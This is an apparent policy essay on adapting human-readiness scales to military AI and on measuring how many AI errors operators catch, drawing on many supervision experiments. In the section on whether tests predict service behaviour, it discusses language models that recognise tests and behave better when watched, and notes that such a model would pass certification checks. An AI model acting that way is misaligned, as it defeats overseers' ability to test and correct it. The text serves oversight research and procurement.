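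An appendix to the draft warns that the two fastest purchasing routes for equipment are "not suitable for very new technologies" for which specialists haven't yet established users' capabilities and limitations. A strict assessor could argue that this rules out those routes for many uses of general-purpose models.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a readiness framework for AI in combat systems. It avoids much of the problem by covering only systems that do specific tasks under human supervision. A buyer who wants a general-purpose model could similarly rate each of its tasks separately. The draft already allows a programme that builds software in small pieces to report how much of the system is at each level, such as 30 per cent at HRL 6 and 20 per cent at HRL 5. For the chatbot, the report might put summarising flags at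 HRL 7 and translating messages at HRL 4, and leave ranking targets unrated.

Limiting a readiness rating to specific tasks works if the software keeps users to those tasks, for instance by providing a button that produces a summary and no box for typing other requests. If there is a box, the limit exists only as an instruction in the manual. Programmes will probably resist the restriction because it removes much of the flexibility they paid for.

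### A test predicts behaviour in service

A model's inputs can change even if the model and its task stay the same, which engineers call drift. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone's vision model trained only on summer images. They would give it a low data rating for winter operations until someone collects winter images. Lavin and colleagues recommend that engineers log the statistical properties of a model's inputs and predictions and look for changes. This monitoring is useful partly because it doesn't require the right answers, which often arrive late.

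A drift alarm doesn't measure how well operators catch the model's errors. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 flags were wrong during the test and analysts caught 80 per cent of them, so ten got through. After the first snow, 150 of every 1,000 are wrong. If analysts still catch 80 per cent, the catch rate on the certificate is still accurate, but 30 false flags reach the planners instead of ten. The catch rate may well fall too, since the analysts have three times as many corrections to make in the same shift. The buyer can use a drift alarm to decide when to test the operators again, but it can't replace the test.

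A harder problem is that some recent language models recognise when they are being tested, which can change how they behave. There is little reason to expect this of a classifier that only labels pictures. If a language model behaves better in the trial than in service, operators see too few of its real errors, and their catch rate comes from an unrepresentative sample. Testers can partly get around this by inserting errors themselves, since those appear however well the model behaves. But they still have to guess what the model would do when it doesn't recognise a test.

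None of the published adaptations solves the problem of a model that behaves well only in tests. Browne and Bailey include a check on whether a system stays within its commanders' intent, and suggest that it could pass if extensive testing finds no violations. Such a model would pass this check. Comparing records from the trial and from service might expose the difference, but only after the system has been certified and fielded.

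### Operators can learn what failure looks like

Under the draft, specialists study errors on older systems at HRL 2, design against them, and handle the rest through training and procedures. This assumes that operators can learn the signs of the remaining failures. Mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, as Browne and Bailey point out, but AI failures can depend on context. An operator can easily tell that a gun has jammed, but a false sentence in a chatbot's summary has the same grammar and tone as a true one, and the classifier draws the same box around a water tanker as around a missile truck.

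Two details in the draft come close to a test for such errors. At HRL 7 and 8, testers may set up scenarios that deliberately induce human errors, but they do this to check that the programme's issue-tracking system records the errors and follows them up. In an example about software for dispatching emergency vehicles, testers at HRL 7 try the final system with failed satellite navigation and "inaccurate vehicle locations". An ambulance shown on the wrong street is a plausible but wrong output. Counting how many dispatchers notice the error would be a first step towards a supervision test, but the draft doesn't include this count.

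Browne and Bailey's remedy is to train operators in what kinds of features a model uses and where it is known to fail. This training can't cover errors that testers haven't seen yet.

Explanations are another possible remedy because they might show that the classifier had relied on a shadow, but unfaithful explanations could make a wrong label more convincing. If users need the model to explain its decisions, Lavin and colleagues would have developers test whether the explanations are faithful and whether they suit the people who will use them, because explanations that help engineers often don't help anyone else.

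The best fix is to test operators on plausible errors, preferably taken from the model's recorded mistakes. The results will also depend on what other information operators have. If an image is ambiguous and the analyst has no second sensor or earlier pass to compare it with, neither training nor an explanation can supply the missing evidence. A low catch rate would then be a reason to change the workflow, since the analyst may be doing as well as anyone could.

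### People and machines keep the same jobs

The scale handles this assumption better than the others. The draft allows for the split of work between people and technology to "vary dynamically over time", and at HRL 7 and 8 specialists must check how well the system supports people when work passes between them and the technology. *Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) identifies the HRL 3 and HRL 5 questions about this split as especially relevant to human-machine teams. Those checks would suit a system with planned modes, such as the Patriot, which has automatic and semi-automatic modes.

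They are less suited to a gradual shift after fielding. The draft's questions for HRL 9 cover training, upgrades and the tracking of problems, but not whether the machine now does more of the work than it did in the test. Suppose a unit adds an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can carry out a series of actions on its own. At first the agent drafts summaries of the flags. A few months later the unit lets it close duplicates, and then withdraw flags that it classifies as wrong. The analysts, who used to judge pictures, now judge the agent's decisions about pictures, and no one has tested how well they do that.

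*The Dynamics of Trust in AI Systems* (Okuda and Uchihira, 2026) describes a similar progression in business. In the first of its four phases, an organisation only collects and displays data. In the second, a model makes predictions and people decide. In the third, the model makes most decisions and people handle exceptions, and in the fourth the model works almost alone. Okuda and Uchihira surveyed 171 people responsible for digital projects in their organisations about five aspects of trust in AI. None of the differences between phases reached the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and only 14 respondents were in the last phase. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone could correct the model. The phases are useful for describing the shift, but the survey is weak evidence about its effects.

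An assessor can deal with the formal part of the shift by tailoring the scale. The operational envelope would list every action the machine may take without approval, and any addition would count as a new use that needs its own rating. This rule is enforceable because somebody has to grant the machine each new permission.

The machine's share of the work can also grow without any new permission. Analysts who used to open every picture may start approving flags in batches, perhaps because the last few hundred were right. Yalim and Handley list complacency among operators of mature systems as something fixed checkpoints may miss. Records of how long analysts spend on each flag could reveal this complacency, although analysts also get faster with experience.

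### The buyer can look inside

An HRL rating depends on an expert within the development team who can see the task analyses, prototypes and earlier test reports. The buyer of a commercial model may have access to little more than the finished product. The supplier may treat the training data, the model's built-in instructions and its own test results as trade secrets. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that their transparency criteria often conflict with the "proprietary opacity of foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

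The usual remedy is to write requirements into the contract. For business software bought commercially, the draft recommends requiring frequent user testing. Browne and Bailey want clauses on performance and data rights, so that the military isn't left with a model it can't inspect or update. These are reasonable requests, but a supplier with plenty of other customers can refuse them.

In a supervision test, testers can measure the catch rate even if the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) are secret. They do need the exact version that operators will use, realistic inputs and permission to record what happens.

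Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on have less guidance on where to look for failures. If the supplier disclosed that the training pictures included no snow, the testers would try snow first. Without that information they may never try it, and the catch rate will cover only the conditions they happened to choose. If the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the result no longer applies to the system in use. Evidence for the early readiness levels may also be missing, because a company that built a model for the general public had no reason to study intelligence analysts.

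### Pairing technical and social criteria

Yalim and Handley's paper is the most direct attempt to adapt the HRL scale to machine learning. Handley also served on the committee that drafted the standard. The paper keeps the nine levels and gives each one two exit criteria. The technical criterion covers the model and its data, and the social criterion covers the people who work with it. A system has to meet both to move up a level.

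The paper's example is a model that decides which repairs are most urgent. At present, engineers, technicians and managers read a large number of failure records and set the priorities. They have different experience and interpret the records differently. The model is supposed to make the rankings more consistent and reduce the workload.

At HRL 3, the technical task is to identify several candidate models and design experiments to find the best one and its best settings. On the social side, the team analyses what users need and turns this into requirements, such as how the system should notify staff that a job is urgent. The example includes no requirement that staff catch a wrong ranking, so a buyer would have to add one at this level.

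At HRL 6, engineers connect the model to the existing work-order system and verify that its results change the order of jobs as intended. Maintenance staff then use the combined system in a realistic simulation or a real workplace, on tasks ranging from routine work to emergencies. This tests how efficiently the model helps them set priorities. HRL 6 would also be a good place to test whether staff object when a cracked pump is given a low score, but the scheme doesn't include such a trial.

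At HRL 9, the technical criterion covers monitoring in service, with periodic evaluations by human systems experts and audits of the model's decisions for bias. The social criterion covers privacy, fairness and transparency. By this level, the social criterion is mostly about the model's effects on society and much less about the people supervising it, so a system could meet it even if technicians accepted every score the system gave them.

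The example also relies on an unreliable standard for correct answers. At HRL 5, the team checks whether the model's outputs agree with expert judgement, but the model was built because staff judge the same records differently. A supervision test needs a better reference, which for maintenance might be later breakdowns. A pump that failed a week after getting a low urgency score, for example, probably should have scored higher.

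The pairing is useful because a team can't use an accurate model to make up for neglecting users, and a manager can see which half is behind. Programmes already get some of this benefit by reporting the TRL and the HRL side by side. Yalim and Handley add detail on machine-learning work, such as labelling data and retraining models, that neither scale covers well.

They present the maintenance example as an illustration, with no measured results, and call for evidence that the framework reduces human error or saves money. Published applications of the HRL scale are scarce in other fields too. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to ensure safety in automation* looked at remote control centres for oil and gas production and for an automated ferry, and found no earlier descriptions of the scale in use in either industry.

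Many of the social criteria, such as "trust calibration", also have no standard objective measure, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system. Catch rates and false-alarm rates could serve as a partial measure. An analyst whose trust is well calibrated should accept most correct flags and reject most wrong ones, and testers can count both.

The lack of a clear trigger for re-rating is harder to fix. Yalim and Handley warn that drift, bias and changes in how people use a system may develop "silently" between formal assessments. Re-rating systems on a fixed schedule would help, but their scheme is already expensive because it needs experts in both AI and human factors, longer development and money for years of monitoring. They concede that this may be impractical for smaller organisations.

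Yalim and Handley consider generative models a poor fit for the framework. The models' outputs are hard to predict, and conventional reliability measures are poorly suited to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Yalim and Handley suggest that the framework may need "fundamental rethinking" for these models, which make up much of what the Pentagon now wants to buy quickly.

### Readiness levels for machine learning and combat AI

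Lavin and colleagues, from organisations including NASA, Nvidia and Spotify, devised their scale before chatbots were widely used, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It has ten levels, from first principles at level 0 to deployment at level 9, and a system is only as ready as its least ready part. The scale's best idea is that moving back down it is normal. In one example, a system that inspects metal surfaces for defects went from level 9 back to level 4 to incorporate feedback from the field. The mix of false alarms and missed defects had varied from one site to another, and the team added a check for this to its automated tests.

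A related model helped specialists look for cancer in brain tissue. Lavin and colleagues worried that users would mainly choose slides they found difficult, which would skew the data used to train later versions. Assessors of military systems should worry about the same thing, because analysts' corrections may become training data. Both examples involve human inspectors, but no level of the scale requires testing whether the inspectors catch the model's mistakes.

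Browne and Bailey's framework has five criteria, and a system should reach a minimum standard on each. Alignment means that the system's behaviour matches its commanders' intent. Justified confidence means that test results support relying on the system. Governance covers oversight and accountability, and data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission. The fifth criterion is human readiness. Browne and Bailey say that an independent team should ideally carry out the assessment, to counter the developers' optimism.

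Browne and Bailey call the fifth criterion the "Human Readiness Level", by which they mean that operators have the right training, procedures and degree of trust. The HFES standard uses the same name for the readiness of the technology. A buyer who asks for a Human Readiness Level in a contract without citing ANSI/HFES 400 could get training records from one bidder and usability tests from another.

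They suggest certifying operators in simulations where the operators "must respond correctly in AI-assisted scenarios", which comes closer to testing supervision than anything in the other two schemes. However, they don't require the scenarios to include AI errors, and they set no pass mark. They also report no trial of the framework on a real programme. In urgent cases, they would allow fielding with one criterion only partly met, as long as the programme records the shortfall and tries to reduce the risk.

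A buyer could combine the rule for moving back down the scale, the paired criteria and the certification of operators in simulations. The buyer would still need to add the catch rate, and some of the scale's assumptions would still not hold. The table below lists the third assumption twice because drift and the recognition of tests need different treatment.

| How far repairable | Assumption | Best repair | What it leaves open |
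|---|---|---|---|
| By tailoring | Someone can list the tasks | Rate each task separately and block the others | General-purpose models with an open text box |
| By tailoring | People and machines keep the same jobs | List what the machine may do alone and rate every addition | Operators who gradually stop checking |
| Only with new tests | The design stops changing | Tie the rating to one version and test operators again after updates | Models that keep learning or change faster than anyone can test |
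| Only with new tests | A test predicts behaviour in service, although inputs drift | Monitor the inputs and test operators again when they change | Errors that get through before the new test |
| Only with new tests | Operators can learn what failure looks like | Put plausible errors in the test and count how many operators catch | Kinds of error that nobody has recorded |
| Unrepaired | A test predicts behaviour in service, although some models recognise tests | Insert errors by hand and compare test records with service records | What the model does when it doesn't recognise a test |
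| Unrepaired if the supplier refuses access | The buyer can look inside | Contract for access, or test the system from outside | Untested conditions and unannounced changes |

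## How well people supervise machine-learning systems in experiments

A buyer needs a rough idea of what people can achieve before setting a catch rate for the drone-image classifier. A 95 per cent requirement is useless if no team of analysts can meet it, while analysts who barely look at the pictures might meet a 20 per cent one. Experiments can supply a range, but few involve soldiers. In most, volunteers or doctors check computer code, web searches or medical images.

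The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the expert consensus from just before language models came into wide use. The committee expected the most benefit from AI that helps people understand events, because this kind of AI is the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", meaning too detached from the work to step in when it goes wrong. It was more cautious about AI that recommends decisions, which it thought might be useful if people could easily see the basis for each recommendation. It also expected AI to need careful human management for the foreseeable future, according to The Living Library's summary of the report.

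Since then, AI agents have begun to carry out long tasks and hand over finished work, so supervisors often judge a result without having watched the agent produce it. AI working alone now also often outperforms the people who are supposed to check it, so it is less clear what their checking adds.

### Errors in work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this newer kind of supervision in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

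Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A survey of operators after a trial of the classifier could be just as misleading.

The catch rate varied with the error, from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. Beginners caught 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For a buyer, this suggests that analysts who know vehicles well will supervise the classifier better than analysts who know only the software.

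A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

The participants were young volunteers in a laboratory with nothing at stake, and code is quite unlike drone imagery. But one task in three contained a silent defect. That rate is far higher than anyone would accept from a fielded system, and it probably made the defects easier to catch.

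### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. Untrained searchers in other experiments have missed 40 per cent or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

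*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other objects hardly changed, but people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies tended to find bigger shifts and may have inflated the average. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The shift was larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were.

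When an analyst vets a classifier's flags, the rare target is a wrong label. If Wolfe's miss rates applied, analysts vetting 1,000 flags would miss 7 per cent of the errors, or 35, if 500 flags were wrong, but 30 per cent, or three, if only ten were wrong. Far fewer errors get through with the better classifier, even though its analysts catch a smaller share of them. A buyer therefore can't compare catch rates from two tests unless errors were about equally common in both.

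The effect of rarity is smaller in some tasks. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, participants found 48 per cent of the more common targets and 44 per cent of the rare ones. Movement had a larger effect, and participants found only 37 per cent of rare targets in moving displays. Analysts who watch live drone video may therefore do worse than those who check still pictures.

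### Long watches and tired operators

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that its radar operators missed more the longer they watched. Monitoring a machine may be even harder because there is so little to do. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, made this point in comments to the US standards agency NIST on its draft framework for AI risk. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed often, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

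The best military evidence comes from Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Thirty-six active-duty personnel trained for this work searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats over more than 24 hours without sleep. An automatic system marked likely targets, but missed some and raised false alarms. With its help, the participants' accuracy held steady as they tired, but their judgement of their own accuracy and their trust in the system got worse.

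This is close to the drone analyst's job, and the steady accuracy is encouraging. But participants worked without the markings only once, while still alert, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done when tired and unaided, or whether tired people can manage the task without the markings. The loss of self-judgement matters for supervision because a tired analyst may no longer know which flags need checking again.

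### Whether explanations help

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. Each answer came with one of three explanatory summaries. Participants identified 39 per cent of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when given a written justification with linked evidence, and 65 per cent when given a list of the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

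Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. That would explain why the flowchart did worst, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page. The list of assumptions gave participants something specific to doubt. However, each summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer agents' errors may be harder to see.

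Reviews disagree about how much an AI's explanations help the people using it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that AI improved people's performance more when it provided explanations.

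Explanations can improve people's average performance while lowering their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they reject. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and rejecting a wrong output fixes it while rejecting a correct one spoils it. Without explanations, people accept 80 per cent of the correct outputs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, and end up with 780 right results. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They now get 850 right, but their catch rate has fallen from 60 per cent to 40. A supplier could honestly report the improvement in average performance without ever measuring the catch rate.

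### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in a military setting with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

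Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people over-reliant. The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

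Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. This time they measured the effect of wrong AI advice separately. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that it led cadets to change their answer 8 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the comparison group.

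Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference, but they can't show it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two options. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but it can't rule out the effects of other differences between volunteers from a military academy and an online sample surveyed three years earlier.

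The 8 per cent figure also makes the cadets look like better supervisors than they were. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft and then gets advice with the same mistake has no reason to change the answer. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, and wrong advice then misled them in 8 per cent of cases, they would have ended with the right answer about 70 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. The real figure was probably lower because those rounds had no time limit.

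Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this may mostly reflect how they counted rather than serious distrust. They say they included only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they count 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the expected total of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × five rounds × 44 per cent, or about 520). Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

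Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", even though its advice was wrong just as often. Telling operators that their system has a certificate could similarly make them less critical of it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse than the cadets. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 per cent to 46.

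The gap between the two groups may be partly because the cadets had to answer before they saw any advice. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites work in which people relied too much on computer markings on medical images, especially when the markings appeared at the start rather than after a first reading. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that face-matching accuracy fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It also cites early evidence for giving AI advice only as a second opinion, and adds that participants in experiments may agree with the AI too easily because mistakes have no consequences for them. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that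 the doctors would have caught an incorrect assessment.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Their 2026 update, which covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

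The second comparison in the update uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, two largely separate sets of studies have similar findings. A buyer can't assume that adding a person to an accurate classifier will improve accuracy, since the person may overrule more correct labels than wrong ones.

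This is weaker as an argument for removing the supervisor, because the averages count all errors equally and commanders consider some errors worse than others. If an analyst wrongly withdraws 20 flags on real trucks but stops one strike on a farmer's tanker, the team's accuracy falls, yet many commanders would accept that result.

### Time to step in

In driving simulators, people usually need a few seconds to take back control after an alarm. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* studied failures that raise no alarm and graded each by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A buyer could similarly grade an AI system's errors by how much time is left before someone acts on a false flag. But the drivers' reaction times wouldn't apply to analysts, because a driver can see the car drifting and an analyst has to work out that a label is wrong.

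The experiments with agents give a better idea of the time needed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the code. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants took between five and nine minutes to judge a wrong answer, partly because they were thinking aloud. At 10.8 minutes each, one person could check about 44 pieces of work in an eight-hour shift. Checking a single labelled picture is much quicker, but checking a summary of many flags or a ranked list of targets is more like checking the agents' work.

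Stepping in early isn't always best. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and Chen (2026) found that agents working on computers and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps. They recommend that people concentrate on the errors an agent is unlikely to fix. This could save a lot of effort when an agent is searching a database, but it is a poor rule when the next step can't be undone, as the Patriot crews found in 2003.

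### What improves supervision

Practice with feedback is the most promising remedy. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then caught 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. The experiment had no control group without feedback, so practice alone may account for some of the gain. Participants' confidence remained as unreliable as before.

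Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, the approach that had done best in their earlier test. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Evidence that a supplier's new display saves time is therefore not enough to show that it improves supervision.

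Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of the rest. These figures are self-reported, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not reliably differ.

Attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra test cases among real ones did no better than having a second person check each image. Rewards may also help, since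 people in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal.

Cutting the number of decisions may do more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with people's files, and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. An analyst who has to approve every flag can't turn off the requests, but can approve them without checking, which has much the same effect.

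The share of outputs that people need to check also varies between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39 per cent of one system's work and 30 per cent of the other's. A buyer who asks suppliers for this review rate as well as for accuracy can estimate how many analysts each system would need.

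Other proposals are sensible but lack trial results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and giving supervisors who miss them a break or retraining. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from approving an output should check it. Vaccaro and colleagues' update found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, which fits the National Academies' advice to use AI mainly to help people understand events. That finding is only a correlation, so a buyer should test a new division of work before relying on it.

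### A realistic catch rate

Four of these experiments give something close to a catch rate for plausible errors.

| Experiment | Supervisors | How often the AI was wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | Two answers in three | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
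| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20% for the least experienced, 46% for the most |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | About half the advice | Roughly 70%, estimated from practice scores |

On this evidence, a buyer should plan on operators catching between 40 and 70 per cent of plausible errors, and fewer if the operators are inexperienced. A supplier who promises more than 90 per cent may be right about obvious errors, such as an empty field labelled as a missile truck, but should have to demonstrate that rate on difficult ones. Real stakes and proper training could improve the rate. Operators would probably catch a smaller share of errors in a good system, where errors are rare, but no experiment in the table tested this.

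False-alarm rates are even less certain. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants judged between 0 and 17 per cent of correct answers to be wrong, depending on the display, but each figure comes from only 12 judgements.

If 50 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, an analyst who catches 40 to 70 per cent of the errors misses between 15 and 30. Adding a second analyst helps less than one would expect from simple arithmetic, because both tend to miss the same difficult errors. Suppose half the errors are as hard as Dissanayake and colleagues' hardest task, with a catch rate of 8 per cent, and half are as easy as their easiest, with 75 per cent. One analyst catches about 42 per cent overall. If all errors were equally hard to catch, adding a second, equally good analyst would raise this to 66 per cent. With this mix, the pair catches only 55 per cent, even if they work independently,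 because the second analyst catches few of the hard errors that the first missed.

A buyer who can tolerate only five undetected errors in 1,000 flags would need analysts who catch 90 per cent of the 50 wrong flags. If analysts can catch only 60 per cent, the supplier has to cut the number of wrong flags to about 12, and probably a little further, because analysts will miss a larger share of errors when errors are that rare.

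## Designing a test that operators and system can fail

A supplier who claims that analysts catch 90 per cent of false flags should have to show it in a test that a weaker team would probably fail. If every participant passes, the errors may have been too easy to catch. Testers can control the difficulty with seeded faults, which are known errors they place among the system's normal outputs. Before the first session, the buyer should write down the pass rule, the system version, the user group and the test conditions, because everyone will be tempted to change them once results come in.

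### Starting from the harm

Testers first need to know which errors operators have to catch. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a form of hazard analysis called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can find dangers in a system even when all its parts work as designed.

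An assessor begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. For the drone-image classifier, one loss is a strike on a farmer's water tanker, and the hazard is a mistaken flag on the planners' target list. The assessor then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they receive. The classifier sends flags to the analyst, the analyst passes them on or withdraws them, and the planners may report what they later learned about the vehicle.

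STPA lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to the analyst's power to withdraw flags, they are:

- Not acting. The analyst leaves a false flag in place, which lowers the catch rate.
- Acting when it does harm. The analyst withdraws a correct flag, which raises the false-alarm rate.
- Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order. The analyst withdraws a false flag after the planners have fixed their list.
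- Stopping too soon or carrying on too long. The analyst suspends all flags from a district, then lifts the suspension before anyone has corrected the fault.

Finally, the assessor looks for causes, such as a blurred picture, an outdated map or a full queue, and includes each plausible one as a test condition.

The guidebook cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes when a team of experts applied STPA, shortly before the flight tests. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some issues concerned supervision. The procedures for passing control between human and machine were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may not have been safe. STPA doesn't estimate probabilities.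 The quality of the analysis also depends heavily on who carries it out, so a buyer should include serving analysts in the team.

### What operators must observe, predict and direct

Interdependence analysis extends the task analysis to cover what the person and the machine need from each other at each step. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts the method for the Navy's weapon safety evaluators.

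The assessor makes a table with a row for each task and the abilities it requires. For each ability, the assessor colours the cells for the person and the machine green if they can do the task, yellow if they are less than perfectly reliable, orange if they have some ability but not enough, and red if they have none. A row with only one capable performer is a single point of failure. The assessor then works out what the operator must be able to observe, predict and direct. For the classifier, part of the result might look like this:

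| Task | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one label | The full-resolution picture beside the label | Conditions that make labels unreliable, such as snow | Withdraw the flag |
| Look for a repeated error | Earlier flags of the same type | Other vehicles the classifier is likely to mislabel | Recall the earlier flags |
| Deal with a bad district | The share of flags withdrawn there today | Whether conditions will improve before the next flight | Suspend flags from that district |

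Some designs fail at this stage, before any operator takes part. If the display can't show earlier flags, the analyst has no practical way to discover that the classifier has mislabelled every tanker of one type.

Nagy and Miller's example is a pair of robots that deliver packages. The user's screen shows each robot's location, current activity and planned route. The user can take manual control, cancel a delivery, or check the recipient visually. The user can also replace the machine-learning method for recognising recipients with a conventional one, so stopping the robot is no longer the only remedy.

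Nagy and Miller use the method because MIL-STD-882 requires a detailed code check for critical software functions, which is impractical for a machine-learning model. They propose adding human involvement until the function no longer counts as critical, which illustrates the standard's incentive to point to a human supervisor. An abort button that nobody would press in time might be enough to change the classification. They also acknowledge that the colours are subjective, so a green cell for the operator is a prediction that the buyer still has to test.

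### Setting the deadline

For each serious error, the operator's total time has to satisfy a simple inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

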